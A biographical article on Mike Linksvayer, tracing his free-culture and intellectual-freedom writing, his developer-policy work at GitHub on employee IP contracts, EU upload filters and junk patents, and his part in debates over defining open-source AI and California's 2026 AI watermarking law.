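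Linksvayer preferred fully free licenses and thought that building free works was a better use of time than attacking the restrictive licenses. One of his reasons, which he called "pure rationalization," was that he worked for an organization that offered both kinds. After he left the organization's management, his tone changed more than his opinion. He had already called the ban on adaptations misguided in the essay, but in the 2013 post recommending CC0, he wrote that it had "no business" in a set of licenses called Creative Commons.

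He also co-wrote *Collaborative Futures* (2010) in a "book sprint", in which a group writes a whole book in about a week. His co-authors were Adam Hyde, Astra Taylor, Mushon Zer-Aviv, Michael Mandiberg, Aleksandar Erkalovic, Alan Toner, Marta Peirano and Sissu Tarka. In January 2015 he, Paul Keller, Tessa Askamp, Maarten Zeinstra and Catharina Maracke published the paper "Towards a Design Space for a Commons Provenance System". Provenance here means the record of where a shared work came from. He also contributed chapters to *The Wealth of the Commons* and *The Data Journalism Handbook*, both from 2012, and said he hoped his chapter in the handbook was "the least relevant chapter in the whole book".

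### From free culture to intellectual freedom

By 2013, the main theme of Linksvayer's blog was what he called "intellectual freedom". He applied the phrase to patents and innovation policy as well as copyright, so it covered more than "free culture". In *Post Blogs* (2015), he explained how he thought shared projects could change the law. A project such as Wikipedia takes revenue from businesses that depend on restricting information, which leaves fewer people with a reason to defend the restrictions. It also creates a group of people who benefit from sharing and may support laws that favor it.

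He then questioned his own argument, noting that Microsoft's Encarta had already destroyed most of the encyclopedia trade before Wikipedia arrived, and that encyclopedia publishers had never had much influence on copyright law. Volunteers might not be able to compete with the industries that did, such as film and pharmaceuticals. He said this doubt gave him "serious pause".

In July 2008, Linksvayer objected to the phrase "copyright protection". A glass case protects a note scrawled on a napkin, he wrote, while copyright only restricts what other people may do with it. At a data conference in Taipei in 2012, he said that thinking about copyright muddled people's thinking about everything else. Another participant, Tracey Lauriault, answered that copyright might be the only protection marginalized communities had against the exploitation of their traditional knowledge. Linksvayer later wrote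 that his instinct was to separate cases where others shut such communities out of their own heritage from cases where the communities wanted to keep information from the public.

In April 2013 he dedicated his own writing to the public domain, which fits these views, though he later put the Conservancy tutorial under BY-SA. In April 2015 he announced a "soft launch" of the World Intellectual Freedom Organization, a play on the name of the United Nations agency for intellectual property, and asked readers for help and feedback. He had registered a domain name for it in 1998.

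That September he told Menegakis that open licenses had a basic limitation, because each creator had to choose to use one. He wanted campaigners to treat the licenses as "prototypes for public policy" and to persuade governments to require openness. Governments could start with the software they buy and the educational materials they pay for. Linksvayer thought Creative Commons' most important work was supporting such rules for educational materials.

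## How did Linksvayer come to lead developer policy at GitHub, and what does the job involve?

Linksvayer is usually said to have joined GitHub in 2015, but the earliest dated source for a title is Quartz's *GitHub now lets its workers keep the IP* from March 2017, which called him "head of open source policy". By June 2018 he was policy director, according to ZDNet's *GitHub: Changes to EU copyright law could derail open source distribution*. An OECD biography, posted with a session from February 2021, calls him Head of Developer Policy, and GitHub (2021) used the same title that December.

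The OECD biography adds that he had previously led open-source compliance at GitHub, which means making sure the company meets the license terms of the open-source code it uses and publishes. It gives no dates. The projects he features on his GitHub profile, *mlinksva*, fit that background. They include a website that helps programmers choose a license and a program that detects which license a project uses.

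Linksvayer is now Vice President of Policy at GitHub. The Foundation for American Innovation listed him under that title when it published one of his papers in September 2025, and no later source reports a change. His colleague Margaret Tucker signed GitHub's statement on a California AI bill in June 2026, but heads of teams often leave such statements to their staff.

A 2025 version of GitHub's *Our leadership* lists developer policy among the teams led by Shelley McKinley, the chief legal officer. Linksvayer therefore probably reports to her, though the page doesn't mention him. According to Women's Forum's *Shelley McKinley*, she joined GitHub in 2021 and is also a vice president of Microsoft, which agreed to buy GitHub in 2018.

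Tucker was a public policy manager in 2025. Felix Reda, the director of developer policy, was a member of the European Parliament from 2014 to 2019, according to Open Source Initiative's *Senficon*. Peter Cihon worked on AI policy. Justin Colannino, a senior director in 2024, also led a legal team at Microsoft and sat on the Open Source Initiative's board, according to OpenForum Europe's *Justin Colannino* (2024).

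### An employment contract for others to copy

The oldest entry in GitHub's *Posts by Mike Linksvayer*, an archived list that runs to November 2020, announces an employment contract. Technology companies often claim ownership of what their employees create, even in their free time. Quartz recalled the extreme case of Evan Brown, a programmer at Alcatel in Texas who was driving one weekend in 1997 when he thought of a way to make old software work with new hardware. Alcatel fired him and sued for the idea. He lost after seven years and had to spend three unpaid months at its offices writing out the code.

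GitHub published its own, milder contract in March 2017 and invited other employers to use it. In *Work/life balance in employee intellectual property agreements* (2017), Linksvayer explained that GitHub owned a work only if an employee had made it as part of the job and it either related to a current or planned GitHub product, was for GitHub's own use, or drew on GitHub's intellectual property or endorsement. An engineer who wrote a chess game on a company laptop would own the game. California law was less generous because it protected only work that employees did on their own time and equipment. Linksvayer told Quartz that free time could include quiet periods during working hours.

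One developer warned Quartz that looser rules might not help employees, because they are less clear than a strict contract and ambiguity favors the side with lawyers. Version 2.0, which GitHub announced in December 2020 in *Inspired by Open Source* (2020), addressed part of this problem. According to the project's *Releases* page, it gave the company a license to use work that related to its business but fell outside the employee's job. For example, if an engineer hired to work on billing writes a code-search tool at home, the engineer keeps the tool and GitHub may use it.

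GitHub hoped the contract would become an industry standard. GitLab (2017), a competitor, mentioned it that December when loosening its own rules.

### Upload filters and European copyright law

In 2018 GitHub campaigned against Article 13 of a proposed European Union copyright directive, which would have made websites responsible for copyright infringement in what their users uploaded. To protect themselves, sites would have needed filters that compared each upload with a database of protected works. Abby Vollmer, GitHub's policy liaison, opened the post *EU wants to require platforms to filter uploaded content (including code)* (2018) with a mock error message in which such a filter rejects a programmer's code.

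Linksvayer made the technical case to ZDNet on June 20, the day a committee of the European Parliament approved the draft by 14 votes to 9, with 2 abstentions. He said filters would fail in one of two ways because most software, including proprietary software, contains open-source components. For example, a company might register its accounting program with a filter, and the program might include an open-source library for handling dates. A strict filter would block the thousands of other projects that lawfully contain the same library, and a lenient one would miss real copying. Wrongly blocked files would also affect other people by "literally breaking builds", as Linksvayer put it, because many programs automatically fetch components from GitHub when programmers assemble them.

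He also argued that the directive's purpose was unrelated to code. Its supporters wanted to close a "value gap" between what platforms earned from music and films and what artists received, whereas programmers who choose an open-source license want others to copy their work.

Parliament voted that September to exempt "open source software developing platforms", according to GitHub's *What's next for the EU copyright proposal?* (2018). The exemption survived the final negotiations in February 2019, according to GitHub's *The EU Copyright Directive* (2019). GitHub says it achieved this together with the developers it mobilized. Many other organizations had raised the same fear, so it is hard to tell how much GitHub's campaign mattered. Linksvayer's documented part in the campaign is his statement to ZDNet.

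### The rest of the job

GitHub's policy site, *Fighting for developers*, defines its field as "laws, regulations, norms, and standard practices". GitHub's *Fighting for developers* (2021), a review of the team's work in 2020, gives the clearest picture of what this involves from year to year. Plushcap, a site that indexes company blogs, lists Linksvayer as the review's author.

The copyright campaign led to more work because each EU country had to write the directive into its own law. GitHub persuaded the Netherlands to move the exemption for software platforms into the binding part of the Dutch version. GitHub also commented on rules in India about websites' liability for their users, supported court challenges to US restrictions on visas for skilled workers and students, and briefed congressional staff on how 56 million developers used the site.

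Another long-running effort concerned US sanctions, which had kept GitHub from offering its full service in Iran. The company began negotiating with the US Treasury in 2019 and obtained a license shortly before the review appeared. GitHub also committed $1 million to a legal defense fund for developers accused of hosting code that breaks digital locks. US law restricts such code even when nobody has copied anything unlawfully.

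In 2018 Linksvayer urged Congress to restore net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. In 2020 he wrote about *Google v. Oracle*, a Supreme Court case on whether copyright restricts the reuse of software interfaces, the commands through which one program uses another. At a United Nations forum in 2021 he spoke about how governments could use open-source software to depend less on foreign suppliers.

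He returned to patents in November 2025 with *Developers still need the right to challenge junk patents* (2025), which Plushcap also lists under his name. Since 2011, US law has let anyone ask the patent office to cancel a patent because the invention was obvious or not new. This procedure, called inter partes review, costs much less than a federal lawsuit. In 2023 the patent office proposed making these challenges harder, which GitHub opposed in *Developers need the right to challenge junk patents* (2023). Linksvayer thought the office's 2025 proposal was much worse, because it would rule out many challenges altogether.

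Suppose the owner of a weak patent on progress bars sues a large company, which defends itself badly and loses. The owner later sues a two-person startup that has found an older program with the same feature. Under the proposal, the startup could not request a review, because another forum had already upheld the patent. Even where a review remained possible, anyone who requested one would have to give up arguing in court that the patent was invalid. Linksvayer asked developers to send the patent office comments by December 2. He didn't discuss the interests of patent owners who have to defend the same patent repeatedly.

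### What makes an AI system open source?

In about 2022, the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, held a series of discussions called Deep Dive: AI, which GitHub sponsored. Linksvayer wrote *OSI's Deep Dive is an essential discussion on the future of AI* as GitHub's Head of Developer Policy. The OSI labeled the essay "sponsor opinion", so it states the company's position as well as his own.

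His main question was what "open source" could mean for an AI model. Programmers change an ordinary program by editing its source code. A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. People can adapt a model by training it further, which requires the weights but not the original data. But if the model learned something wrong from that data, they may need the data to find out why.

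Linksvayer asked whether a trained model could ever count by itself as source under the GPL, which defines source as the preferred form for making changes, and if not, what else its makers would have to release. He also asked how they should handle training data that contained personal information. He did not answer these questions, but pointed out that they had become urgent because drafts of the EU's AI Act referred to open-source AI, which nobody had yet defined.

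Linksvayer had called open licenses prototypes for public policy in 2015, and in the essay he returned to this theme, suggesting that AI might lead free-software activists to campaign for regulation as well as defend their licenses. He was optimistic about programming assistants, including GitHub's own Copilot, and did not mention that many programmers objected to GitHub training Copilot on their public code. Software Freedom Conservancy, one of the critics, began urging projects to leave GitHub in 2022.

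He came back to the definition in *Calibrating Openness in AI* (2025), which the Foundation for American Innovation published on September 12, 2025. The foundation lists the paper under his name, and it is unclear whether he had co-authors. The paper replaces the yes-or-no question with three scales, which it calls axes:

- **Materials:** what the developer publishes, such as weights, code or data.
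- **Permissions:** what other people may do with it.
- **Production context:** how the developer organizes the work of building and maintaining the model.

Two models can therefore have the same files and license and still differ in openness, if one company builds the first alone and a community maintains the second. The paper also distinguishes three baselines. Its summary does not define them, but they usually mean something like this:

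| Baseline | What people can usually do |
|---|---|
| Publicly available weights | Download and run the model, under a license that may forbid some uses |
| Open weights | Use, change and share the weights for any purpose |
| Open-source AI | Also study how the developer made the model, using its code and either the training data or detailed information about it |

The paper matches different degrees of openness to different goals. Open weights are enough to spread the technology widely. Outsiders auditing a model also need some documentation, which can be brief. Complete releases matter most for science, and public programs could pay for them. This approach is more useful to a legislator than a single definition of openness, because a law can require the kind that serves its purpose. The paper also argues that copyright rules on training data are especially important for open models.

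GitHub made related arguments as a company. In 2023, it and other organizations published a policy paper on the EU's AI Act and sent a letter asking for changes to protect open-source developers, according to *How to get AI regulation right for open source* (2023). GitHub also submitted comments to the US government on whether to restrict publishing model weights. Linksvayer led the policy team at the time, but his part in writing these documents is unknown.

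### The dispute over California's AI law

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of popular AI systems to put hidden, machine-readable marks in the images, video and audio that these systems produce. Developers who licensed their systems to others also had to revoke the license if they knew that a licensee had removed the marking function.

In 2026 the legislature considered SB 1000, a bill to amend the law before it took effect in August. The June version kept the duty to cut off such licensees, gave developers 72 hours to do it, and extended the law to systems with fewer than a million users. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis for a June 16 hearing, recorded no opposition.

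A week later, Tucker (2026) announced in *GitHub joins coalition advocating for fixes to California AI Transparency Act* that GitHub had joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in asking for changes. The coalition argued that open-source licenses are perpetual and irrevocable, so developers who used them could not comply. It proposed that developers should only have to tell users about good practice in their documentation, as under an EU code of practice. Linksvayer's only visible connection with the campaign is that a user called mlinksva, his GitHub username, shared Tucker's post on the discussion site Hacker News.

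Bradley Kühn responded for Software Freedom Conservancy, on whose board Linksvayer had once served. *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* (Kühn, 2026) accused the companies of misdirection but did not mention Linksvayer. Kühn's main arguments were that the AI systems in wide use were not free software, so the question did not arise; that licenses without copyleft let a company add its own terms, including the ones California wanted; and that copyleft licenses already had rules for laws that conflicted with them.

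The text of version 3 of the GPL supports some of what each side said. Suppose a company releases an image generator under this license, and a user removes the hidden marks and publishes the changed version with its source code. The license makes the user's rights "irrevocable provided the stated conditions are met", and keeping the marks is not one of those conditions. The company would have no right to revoke the user's license, yet the June bill would have required it to. The license also bars the company from adding most further restrictions. GitHub was therefore right that the bill and the license conflicted.

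Kühn was right that "irrevocable" needs a qualification, because people who break the GPL's terms lose their rights automatically. GitHub knew this, as Linksvayer had announced some years earlier that the company was joining the GPL Cooperation Commitment, whose signatories promise to give violators time to correct their mistakes before they lose their rights.

Kühn relied mainly on section 12 of the license, which covers people whose other legal obligations contradict it. If they cannot satisfy both, they "may not convey it at all", so they must stop distributing the program. Section 12 therefore resolves the conflict by preventing the release, which is the kind of harm GitHub was warning about. Kühn thought the conflict would arise only if the company broke the disclosure rules, but the June bill required the company to put the power of termination in the license from the start.

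His argument about licenses without copyleft has a similar weakness. A company could take the permissive MIT license and add a term ending the rights of anyone who removed the marks. The company would then comply with the law, but the software would not be open source because users would no longer be free to change it as they liked.

The claim that the systems concerned are not free software is stronger. The Conservancy wrote in its template letter to legislators that none of the companies released a complete generative AI system under an open-source license, and Kühn noted that GitHub had not named any system the bill would affect. But Kühn was mostly describing services that run on a company's servers. Black Forest Labs had published the weights of one of its image models under the Apache License, a permissive license whose copyright grant is, by its terms, irrevocable. Whether this makes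 the model open source depends on the definition Linksvayer had asked about in 2022, but revoking the license poses the same problem either way.

The bill became law on September 30, 2026, in a form that removed most of the conflict. According to the text on CalMatters (2026), a developer who learns that a licensee has removed the marks now has 72 hours to either end the license or send a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to restore the marks or stop using the system, and must report back. If the licensee does neither or sends no report, the developer must inform the state's attorney general. *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as replacing the old revocation rule.

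Developers can now comply without changing an open-source license, which was the coalition's main request. They must still do much more than provide the notice in documentation that the coalition had proposed, and users who remove the marks are now accountable to the state. The change came after the coalition's letter, but there is no direct evidence that the letter caused it.
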